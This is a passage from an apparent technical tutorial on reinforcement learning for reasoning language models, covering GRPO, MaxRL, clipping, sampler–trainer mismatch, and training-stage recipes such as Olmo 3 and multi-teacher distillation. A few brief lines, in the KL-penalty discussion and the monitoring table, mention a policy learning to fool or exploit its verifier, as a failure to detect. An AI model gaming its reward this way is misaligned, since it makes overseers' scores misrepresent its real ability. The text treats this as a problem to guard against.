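Rollouts are expensive, so developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. For each token, it maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

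where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function forces the ratio into the given range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage stops receiving a gradient once its probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the gradient stops below 0.08. A token that has moved in the wrong direction keeps its full gradient, so later steps can correct it.

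PPO calculates advantages with a value model, a second language model that learns to predict, at every token, the reward the response will eventually earn. This gives each token its own advantage. But the value model takes up memory, and Lambert notes that researchers have not established how best to train one from a language model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, replaces the value model with a comparison among rollouts:

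1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. Each response gets the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response has this advantage.
4. One or more gradient steps increase the objective

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

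where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$.

Suppose the group has eight rollouts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Four common methods give these advantages:

| Method | Advantage | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | $r_i$ − mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | $r_i$ − mean of the other seven | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | ($r_i$ − mean) / std | +1.73 | −0.58 |
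| MaxRL | ($r_i$ − mean) / mean | +3.00 | −1.00 |

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, excludes each rollout's own reward from its baseline, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. MaxRL comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In every row, each correct rollout gets three times the weight of each incorrect one, with the opposite sign. The methods therefore differ only in the size of the step they take on each problem, and so in how much of the training goes to hard problems.

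### How objectives weight easy and hard problems

For a problem with pass rate $p$, the average update has the form $w(p)\, \nabla p$. With only a mean baseline, $w(p)$ is 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group, while maximum likelihood follows the gradient of $\log p$, which is $\nabla p / p$. MaxRL lies between expected reward and maximum likelihood, depending on a whole number $T$ called its order:

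| Objective | $w(p)$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.9$ | Hard relative to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| MaxRL, $T = 8$ | $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$ | 5.7 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 10 | 1.1 | 9 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model nearly always solves and problems it nearly always fails. Both get more weight than a problem it solves half the time, for which $w$ is 2. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that the extra weight on very easy problems contributes to the loss of diversity seen after GRPO training.

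The gradient $\nabla p$ also depends on difficulty. Decugis and colleagues show that it equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of right and wrong responses. The total weight on a problem is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$ for expected reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1-p$ for maximum likelihood. At a pass rate of 0.01, these are about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.99. Such a problem contributes almost nothing to the expected-reward gradient, for the same reason that it contributes almost nothing to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

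### Maximum likelihood as a sum of pass@k gradients

The weight for MaxRL follows from a geometric series. Since $p = 1 - (1-p)$,

$$\frac{1}{p} = 1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The gradient of pass@k, which is $1 - (1-p)^k$, equals $k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p$. Each term of the series, multiplied by $\nabla p$, is therefore the gradient of pass@k divided by $k$:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

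Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1. MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms, which add up to the weight in the table. At $p = 0.1$, the terms are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the first eight sum to 5.7.

Developers can estimate all the terms at once by averaging the log-probability gradients of the $K$ correct rollouts, dividing by $K$ instead of the number of rollouts $N$. At least one rollout is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. In that case, the average is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla \log p$, because correct rollouts are samples from the posterior over traces. Multiplying this probability by $\nabla \log p$ gives exactly the MaxRL gradient of order $N$. The version with a baseline skips groups with no correct answer, which lowers the order to $N-1$. A group of eight rollouts therefore has order 7, with a weight of 5.2 at $p = 0.1$.

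For ordinary reinforcement learning, a larger group only makes the estimate less noisy. For MaxRL, it also brings the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

The paper compared the objectives in four settings:

- On ImageNet, an image classification dataset, exact maximum likelihood training is possible. With enough rollouts, MaxRL closely followed it, while REINFORCE hardly improved from its low starting accuracy.
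- A model with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from an effectively unlimited supply. With four rollouts per maze, MaxRL beat RLOO with 128. With 16, it beat GRPO with 128.
- A 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 epochs. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at about 30 and reached a higher peak.
- Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts each. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons.

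The claimed gain of up to 20 times in test-time efficiency comes from the Qwen3 experiment, where sampling from the MaxRL models was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as sampling from the GRPO models when a perfect verifier picked out a right answer. That gain is available for programs with thorough tests or for formal proofs, but a user who needs one answer and cannot check it benefits only from the smaller pass@1 gain. The advantage may also depend on the setup. *ANCORA* (2026), which describes a system that trains on questions it generates itself, reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and by the standard deviation in early runs, although these were not a controlled comparison.

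### How much emphasis hard problems should get

More weight on hard problems is not always better. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) replaces the weight $1/p$ with $1/p^\gamma$, so that $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward and $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood. Without a baseline, a group with one right rollout out of eight gets an update 1/8 as strong as a group with eight right rollouts when $\gamma = 0$, equally strong when $\gamma = 1$, and 4.5 times as strong when $\gamma = 2$. A high $\gamma$ therefore gives the largest updates to groups where a single trace determines the update's direction. Zheng proves that a $\gamma$ below 1 can improve the test score more for the same step length. The argument is theoretical, and the best value depends on the problems, the test and the noise.

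Experiments by Decugis and colleagues also favor a moderate emphasis on hard problems. They multiplied the mean-baseline advantage by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, which makes the total push $p(1-p)^\alpha$. This push is strongest at a pass rate of $1/(1+\alpha)$, or one third for $\alpha = 2$. With models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, pass@100 was highest when the push peaked at a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.4. Their method, FADE, adjusts the emphasis during training and beat the best fixed settings at every pass@k on LiveCodeBench.

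*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1, such as how much faster a rewritten program runs. The method treats every reward level as a separate pass mark and divides the credit for each mark equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Four rollouts with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 get weights of 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65, so the best has 5 times the reward of the worst but 13 times the weight. In a code optimization task, models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program, while the model trained with this method reached a 7.7-fold speedup with the best of 1,024 samples.

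### Groups that teach nothing

If all rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Only mixed groups contribute to the gradient, and a group of $G$ rollouts is mixed with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$:

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
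| 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Developers can therefore choose problems of medium difficulty for the current model, or spend more rollouts on the hard ones. Suitable problems become too easy as the policy improves. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, handles this with dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This keeps the amount of useful data per step constant, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes computation.

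Dynamic sampling cannot help with problems the model never solves. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) put two worked examples in half of the training prompts at first and reduced that share to zero by the end. The examples show other problems, so unlike STaR's hint, they don't reveal the answer. With GRPO, this helped in all ten combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points. In Q, a rare programming language, success rose from 5.0% to 26.3%. With RLOO, accuracy at sorting words rose from 20% to 67%, but on a matrix task it fell from 8.7% to 1.7%, so the examples have to suit the task.

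### Length, clipping and the KL penalty

GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length, as some developers also do in supervised fine-tuning. When two wrong responses have the same negative advantage, each token in the longer one is therefore penalized less, which can lead the model to write longer wrong answers.

Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens. Both give equal weight to tokens with the same advantage, so long responses have more total influence. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which removes GRPO's extra weight on very easy problems. Lambert notes a drawback, which is that this also reduces the weight of hard problems with only one or two correct rollouts.

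Symmetric clipping mainly restricts rare tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, whereas a token at 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. So an unusual but useful step gains probability slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard settings as 0.28 for the upper limit and 0.2 for the lower, which would let the rare token reach 0.0128 on the same batch.

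Clipping can also remove the gradient from exactly the tokens that matter. CISPO, another variant, limits the ratio only where it serves as a weight, so every token still contributes. GSPO addresses the instability of single-token ratios in long responses and in mixture-of-experts models. It uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

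If one token in a 10,000-token response doubles in probability and the rest are unchanged, GSPO's ratio for the whole response is about 1.00007. A typical GSPO clipping range is 0.9997 to 1.0004, so this token alone would not trigger clipping. PPO clips each token separately and would have removed this token's gradient if its advantage was positive.

Many reasoning projects, including DAPO, drop the KL penalty. This saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs and lets the policy move further from its starting point. There is more reason to keep the penalty when the verifier is a grading model that the policy could learn to fool, or when the model has other skills to preserve. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, training for pass@k is equivalent to ordinary training with a KL penalty whose strength varies by problem.

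### One reward for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives a 10,000-token response a single advantage, which applies equally to the decisive step and to every "so" and "the". Comparing responses within a group removes some of this noise. In the group with two right rollouts out of eight, the advantages for a phrase that appears in the same context in all eight sum to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, while those for a phrase found only in the two right rollouts sum to +1.5. Long traces usually diverge early, however, so the advantages for most irrelevant tokens cancel only over many groups and training steps.

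A perfect value model would assign credit much more precisely. Among the four traces for 29 + 57, the chance of reaching 86 is 0.15 before the first step. These are the chances as the model writes trace A:

| Step in trace A | Chance of 86 after it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 7 = 16 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| write 6 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| carry 1 | 1.00 | +0.86 |
| 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 | 1.00 | 0 |

The changes add up to 0.85 (before rounding), the advantage that a mean baseline gives to every step. The value model assigns almost all of it to "carry 1". It would not detect the errors in the flawed trace B, though. Only that trace starts with "20 + 50 = 70", and it always ends in 86, so its first step would get the full 0.85 and its false sums would get 0.

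Real value models only approximate these chances, and their errors mislead training. Process rewards are an alternative that also works with GRPO. GRPO normalizes each step's reward within the group, then computes a token's advantage by summing the normalized rewards for the steps that follow.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* looks for the decisive tokens in another way. It first trains a copy of the model with DAPO, then starts again from the original model. In one of every 16 rollouts, the trained copy replaces any token to which it gives a much lower probability than the policy does. That rollout is used for training only if its answer is right. This sped up training, but the comparison is less favorable when it includes training the copy.

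### When sampling and training software disagree

Most systems run the policy in two programs. A fast inference engine, the sampler, generates the rollouts, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the two can assign significantly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The rollouts therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, so the REINFORCE formula no longer holds exactly.

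Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe several causes. The programs may store numbers at different precisions or add them in different orders. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, while 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. In a mixture-of-experts model, the programs may send the same token to different subnetworks. The sampler may also be running older weights, because waiting for the longest rollout in every batch would leave most processors idle.

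Such savings matter because reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. By Lambert's figures, it took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1. For Beam, a model released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many as pretraining.

Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by multiplying each gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. The ratio for a whole response is unusable because tiny differences per token compound over a long trace, as they do in DPO. Developers therefore usually apply the ratio per token and cap it, often at 2, a method called truncated importance sampling (TIS). The cap limits the noise but leaves some of the bias.

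Marek and Ryabinin found that much of the damage comes from a small bias that accumulates. Suppose the trainer gives "carry" a probability of 0.50, the sampler gives it 0.52, and every rollout earns a reward of 1. Training should change nothing, but the average gradient on the raw score of "carry" is 0.52 × 0.50 − 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.02, so the trainer moves toward the sampler. The sampler then receives the new weights, and its error again raises its probability slightly above the trainer's. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem because its teacher stays fixed. A group-mean baseline reduces the drift but does not eliminate it, since the expected advantage partway through a response is usually not zero.

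The proposed remedy, score centering, subtracts this average push at every token. The remainder depends only on how the choice of token relates to the reward. The exact calculation needs the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and storing these would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens. Storing only the 128 most likely tokens and approximating the rest worked equally well and increased training time by less than 1%.

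In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the sampler was made progressively less precise. With mild rounding, even uncorrected training was stable. With heavier rounding, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while TIS reached a training accuracy of 51% and score centering 52%. In the most extreme setting, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12% and all other methods less than 5%. When a smaller model's sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, combining score centering with importance sampling worked best.

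These tests used severe mismatches and short responses as a substitute for long runs with milder mismatches. Lambert writes that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using the method. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a KL penalty for moving away from the sampler.

Engineers can also reduce the mismatch at its source by using calculations whose results do not depend on batch size, 16-bit formats with smaller rounding errors, or recorded routing choices for mixture-of-experts models. These fixes do not remove the effect of old weights, and batch-independent calculations run more slowly.

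### What to watch during a run

| Measure | Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | Falls toward zero or keeps rising | Too much weight on right or wrong responses |
| Response length | Rises without better accuracy, or reaches the limit | Length normalization, or repetitive text |
| Share of mixed groups | Falls steadily | Problems are too easy or too hard |
| Training reward and held-out accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stays level or falls | Memorized problems or an exploited verifier |
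| Ratio of trainer to sampler probabilities | Average moves away from 1, or more ratios reach the cap | Software mismatch or old weights |

Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 each have an entropy of 0.69, and two with 0.99 and 0.01 have 0.06. Decugis and colleagues changed entropy by scaling the negative advantages, which push the model away from wrong responses. Scaling them down made entropy collapse, and scaling them up raised it. Lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of all the others, including tokens the model never samples. Each of these increases is tiny, but Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales small, consistent gradients into full-sized steps.

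They recommend starting with balanced weights and strengthening the negative side only if entropy collapses. Entropy is a useful warning of instability, but in their runs higher entropy did not mean more varied solutions.

Response length should be read alongside the share of responses that hit the length limit. A cut-off response usually earns no reward even if its reasoning was sound, so a limit that is too low trains the model against long solutions. The share of mixed groups should be recorded before dynamic sampling discards the other groups, because afterwards it is always 100%. The average reward of the remaining groups may also hardly change while the model improves.

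To monitor the mismatch between training and inference, the *training inference mismatch* guide in the documentation for Swift, an open training library, recommends tracking the effective sample size. This is 1 divided by the average squared importance weight, after scaling the weights to an average of 1. It equals 1 when all the weights are the same. For weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5, it is 0.57, so the four samples carry about as much information as 2.3 equally weighted ones. Developers can record this without applying any correction, to see whether they need one.

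## Putting the training stages in order

Developers train most reasoning models with several of these methods in turn, and each stage starts from the policy the previous one produced. Demonstrations usually come first, because reinforcement learning needs at least some correct rollouts. Developers differ on what should follow, and on how to combine training in mathematics, programming, chat and other subjects in one model.

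### DeepSeek-R1, from one stage to four

In January 2025 DeepSeek described two models. It trained the first, R1-Zero, by running GRPO directly on the base model, without demonstrations. The model learned to write long traces with checks and corrections, but the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. The reward covered only correct answers and a fixed format, so it didn't favor clear writing.

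R1 added further stages to fix this. Lambert outlines their order:

1. SFT on long reasoning traces. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed the reasoning behavior for this stage, which gave the next one a model that already wrote readable traces.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which raised accuracy in subjects with a checker.
3. SFT on responses sampled from the stage 2 model, after removing the bad ones. DeepSeek added examples of writing and factual questions, which the reasoning problems had not covered.
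4. A final round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts, aimed partly at helpfulness and safety.

### Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data. For Olmo 3, in late 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released both, along with the model as it stood after each stage. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. According to *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter model used these data:

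| Stage | Amount | Content and source |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.25 million examples, two epochs | 42% mathematics and science, 30% code, 19% chat and instruction following; mostly traces from QwQ-32B, with some from DeepSeek-R1 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs, one epoch | Responses from Qwen3-32B preferred to those from Qwen3-0.6B; 10% mathematics, 12% code |
| RLVR | 104,869 prompts | 30,186 mathematics, 30,186 instruction following, 23,110 code, 21,387 chat; from public collections |

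The largest SFT source contains about 753,000 mathematics examples but covers only about 47,000 problems, with 16 traces for each. To choose problems for RLVR, the developers sampled eight rollouts per problem from the 7-billion-parameter model after DPO and dropped the problems it solved more than 62.5% of the time. They reused the filtered set for the larger model to save time.

The table shows the larger model's scores after each stage. OMEGA is a mathematics test, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

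| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR (3.0) | Longer RLVR (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in programming and chat, but it made the model slightly worse at following instructions. RLVR more than reversed that loss. Its largest gains came on OMEGA and the two instruction tests, IFEval and IFBench. Half of RLVR's mathematics prompts came from OMEGA's training set, and many of its instruction prompts used the same kinds of constraint as IFEval. The gain on IFBench is stronger evidence of a general skill, because its constraints did not appear in training.

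For Olmo 3.1, the developers continued the same run from 750 to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Scores in mathematics and instruction following were still rising when the developers ran out of compute, but the chat score had fallen back to its level after SFT, losing all the gain from DPO.

The gain from reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned in earlier stages. The developers also made an Instruct version, which answers without a separate reasoning trace. At 32 billion parameters, it scored 8.2% on the 2025 AIME after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after RLVR. RLVR added 34.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the first release of the Think model. But the finished Instruct model still scored lower than the Think model had after SFT alone, so a large gain from reinforcement learning can just mean that the model was weak beforehand.

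### Reinforcement learning with and without DPO first

The developers tested the order on their 7-billion-parameter model by running 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT model and from the DPO model. These are averages over ten tests:

| Stages | Average | Gain from RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 1.4 |

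*Olmo 3* says reinforcement learning brings a greater improvement after DPO. On these averages, however, the gain was slightly smaller after DPO, and the final score was higher because the DPO model started higher. Each result comes from a single run, and about a third of the final 2.2-point lead comes from GPQA, which the developers list among the noisiest tests in their collection.

Results on individual tests support DPO more clearly than the averages do. On tests that RLVR did not improve, such as AlpacaEval 2, the DPO model kept its lead. On OMEGA, both models ended up at about the same level, and on the 2025 AIME the SFT model nearly caught up. The developers found no test on which the SFT model finished ahead in these comparisons. DPO also takes less time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full search for the best step size took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, while the first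 RLVR run took about five days. A developer who can run only one of the two might therefore choose DPO, which on its own scored higher here than RLVR did.

Reinforcement learning on one subject can also reduce performance on another. Training only on instruction following raised the model's IFEval score but lowered its chat score. Training on all subjects together avoided this. The mixture produced lower rewards during training than single subjects did, but test scores were as good or better, possibly because the model had less opportunity to exploit any one verifier.

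### Specialist teachers and one student

A mixture becomes harder to manage as the number of subjects grows. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how NVIDIA worked around this for the model of the same name. NVIDIA trained the model on most tasks together, then ran a separate stage for software engineering, where rollouts take much longer, and a final stage on human preferences. However, a later stage can undo gains from an earlier one.

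Several developers have since switched to training a separate specialist for each subject, usually with reinforcement learning, and then distilling the specialists into a single student. Each specialist scores the student's rollouts in its own subject. Developers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Each specialist can have its own verifier and settings, and a failed specialist run affects only one subject.

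Lambert traces the recipe to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the student before and after distillation, and for the best teacher on each test:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
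| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

In mathematics and programming contests, the student slightly surpassed its teachers. For creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, and the score still fell by 3.9 points. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of its gap to the teacher, which was the only one in the comparison trained with SFT alone. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a 4-billion-parameter student, which recovered the skills of a finance teacher trained with reinforcement learning but had trouble learning from SFT-trained teachers for medicine and tool use. This is probably because SFT on outside text moves a teacher further from the student, and on-policy distillation works less well when the two models differ a lot. *No Pain, More Gain* proposes starting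 the student from a weighted combination of the teachers' parameters, which brings it closer to them without another round of SFT.

DeepSeek adopted the method for its V4 models, keeping most of the previous pipeline but replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Each specialist went through SFT and then GRPO. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties and limits. During distillation, it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Scoring only the sampled token uses fewer resources, but DeepSeek found that it made the gradient noisy and training often unstable. Storing all these probabilities, more than 100,000 per position, would take too much space, so the system stores the teacher's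 last internal vector and recalculates the probabilities from it.

NVIDIA kept the mixed stage and added distillation after it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that with many kinds of task in the mixture, each contributed only a few samples to a batch, which diluted the training signal. After SFT and one stage of RLVR on all tasks, NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers and distilled them in two rounds. Some second-round teachers started from the first round's student. The RLVR student also served as its own teacher in areas without a specialist, which helps preserve existing skills. RLVR used 16 rollouts per problem, but distillation used one, and more did not help. One is enough because a teacher's scores do not depend on comparing rollouts within a group.

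The recipe has spread quickly, with variations. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. By default, Xiaomi adds a verifier's reward to the teacher's scores, while *Motif 3* reports turning verifier rewards off in this stage. The stage also needs close monitoring. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that scores on some tests peaked within a few distillation steps and then declined, while scores on others were still improving.

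### Comparing ways to combine specialists

These reports describe finished models, so they cannot show how much the recipe itself contributed. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared it with the alternatives on one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. All methods started from the same SFT model, and the score is the share of the specialist's improvement that the combined model achieved:

$$\frac{\text{combined model} - \text{SFT model}}{\text{specialist} - \text{SFT model}}.$$

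On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the SFT model scored 35.8%, the specialist 51.2% and the distilled student 50.4%, so the student achieved 14.6 of 15.4 points, or 95%. The results by subject were:

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
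| Adding the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' rollouts | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

In the sequential run, the model trained on instructions first, then mathematics, then software. Its mathematics accuracy fell during the software stage, while its instruction following persisted through both later stages. Interference therefore depends on the particular subjects, not just on how long ago the model trained on them.

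Distillation scored higher on average than mixed reinforcement learning, but lower on two of the five tests. Ma and colleagues mostly work at Xiaomi, which developed the method. They also report that the student needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples to approach its teachers in instruction following and software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 per subject. This comparison appears to leave out the samples used to train the teachers, so it does not show that the whole recipe needs fewer samples.

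Simpler methods can come close to the multi-teacher method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched it, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites another in which SFT on the specialists' correct responses recovered most of the improvement when the specialists had stayed close to the student. A small team could try these simpler methods first. A large laboratory may care more about developing specialists in parallel than about a few points of accuracy.

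### The best starting point for reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation can also come before reinforcement learning. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared the same student in different ways and then gave each version reinforcement learning with the same data and settings. The text student was Qwen3-8B and its teacher Qwen3-32B. A second pair of models of the same sizes could also process images. The scores are averages over eight text tests and twenty tests for the image models:

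| Preparation | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| SFT on teacher's traces | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

In the text experiment, the SFT model was the best before reinforcement learning and the worst after it. Distillation hardly changed the student's score before reinforcement learning, but the distilled student finished 7.3 points above the unprepared one. Pass@64 did not predict this gain either, since it was 80.4% for the unprepared student and 80.0% for the distilled one.

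Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moves the student toward the teacher without removing alternatives that reinforcement learning could later strengthen. Entropy at words associated with reasoning was 0.97 for the unprepared text student, 1.05 after distillation and only 0.24 after SFT. The SFT model's top choice matched the teacher's slightly more often than the distilled model's did, but its probabilities for the other tokens were further from the teacher's. These results fit the explanation, although the experiment did not vary entropy separately from closeness to the teacher.

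The choice of divergence for distillation also mattered. The table shows the image model's scores with the usual divergence. With the opposite one, which averages over the teacher's tokens, the model scored slightly lower right after distillation, at 60.2, but finished higher, at 64.9. A developer who chose between the two models right after distillation would therefore have picked the one that finished lower.

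These results do not show that SFT is a bad start for every model. Qwen3-8B had already received extensive post-training, so the "no preparation" row does not represent a raw base model, and SFT may have replaced some of its existing skills. Cui and colleagues found that SFT before distillation prevented collapse in a base model that rarely produced a usable solution. Dong and colleagues did not compare the resources that preparation required, and they stopped runs when training became unstable, so the runs may have differed in length.

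Still, the SFT model with the best score is not always the best one to continue with. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work with the same finding. In the Olmo ablation, however, the model with the higher score before RLVR also finished higher. A short reinforcement learning run from each candidate is a safer guide than their current scores. More SFT is not always the best use of time either. In every subject tested in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a model that switched to RLVR after about three epochs of SFT matched or beat one that continued SFT to about five.

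### The shift in compute

Lambert's December 2026 lecture compares pretraining with reinforcement learning for three models in GPU-hours, the number of processors times the hours they ran:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
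| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

Each Beam figure is the reported number of processors multiplied by the length of the stage. Pretraining took "under four weeks", so its total is an upper limit, which makes the ratio a lower limit. The figure for Inkling 2 Small is less certain because Lambert estimated the number of processors used for pretraining, which the developer, Thinking Machines, did not report.

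GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because much of that time goes to generating text, which uses processors less efficiently. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo run, 20 machines generated rollouts for the 8 that did the training, which still spent 75% of their time waiting.

Not every recent model has such a high ratio. Based on the numbers in *Olmo 3*, the 21 extra days for Olmo 3.1 used about 0.11 million GPU-hours, about 11% of the roughly one million used for pretraining. For the largest laboratories, Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning will grow from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

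### Choosing the stages

The right order depends mainly on whether the developer has a stronger teacher model and a reliable checker. Experiments have directly compared several stages only for recipes that use both. The recipes in the other rows below combine results from separate experiments, so they are starting points for a small trial.

| Available | Stages, in order | What to check |
|---|---|---|
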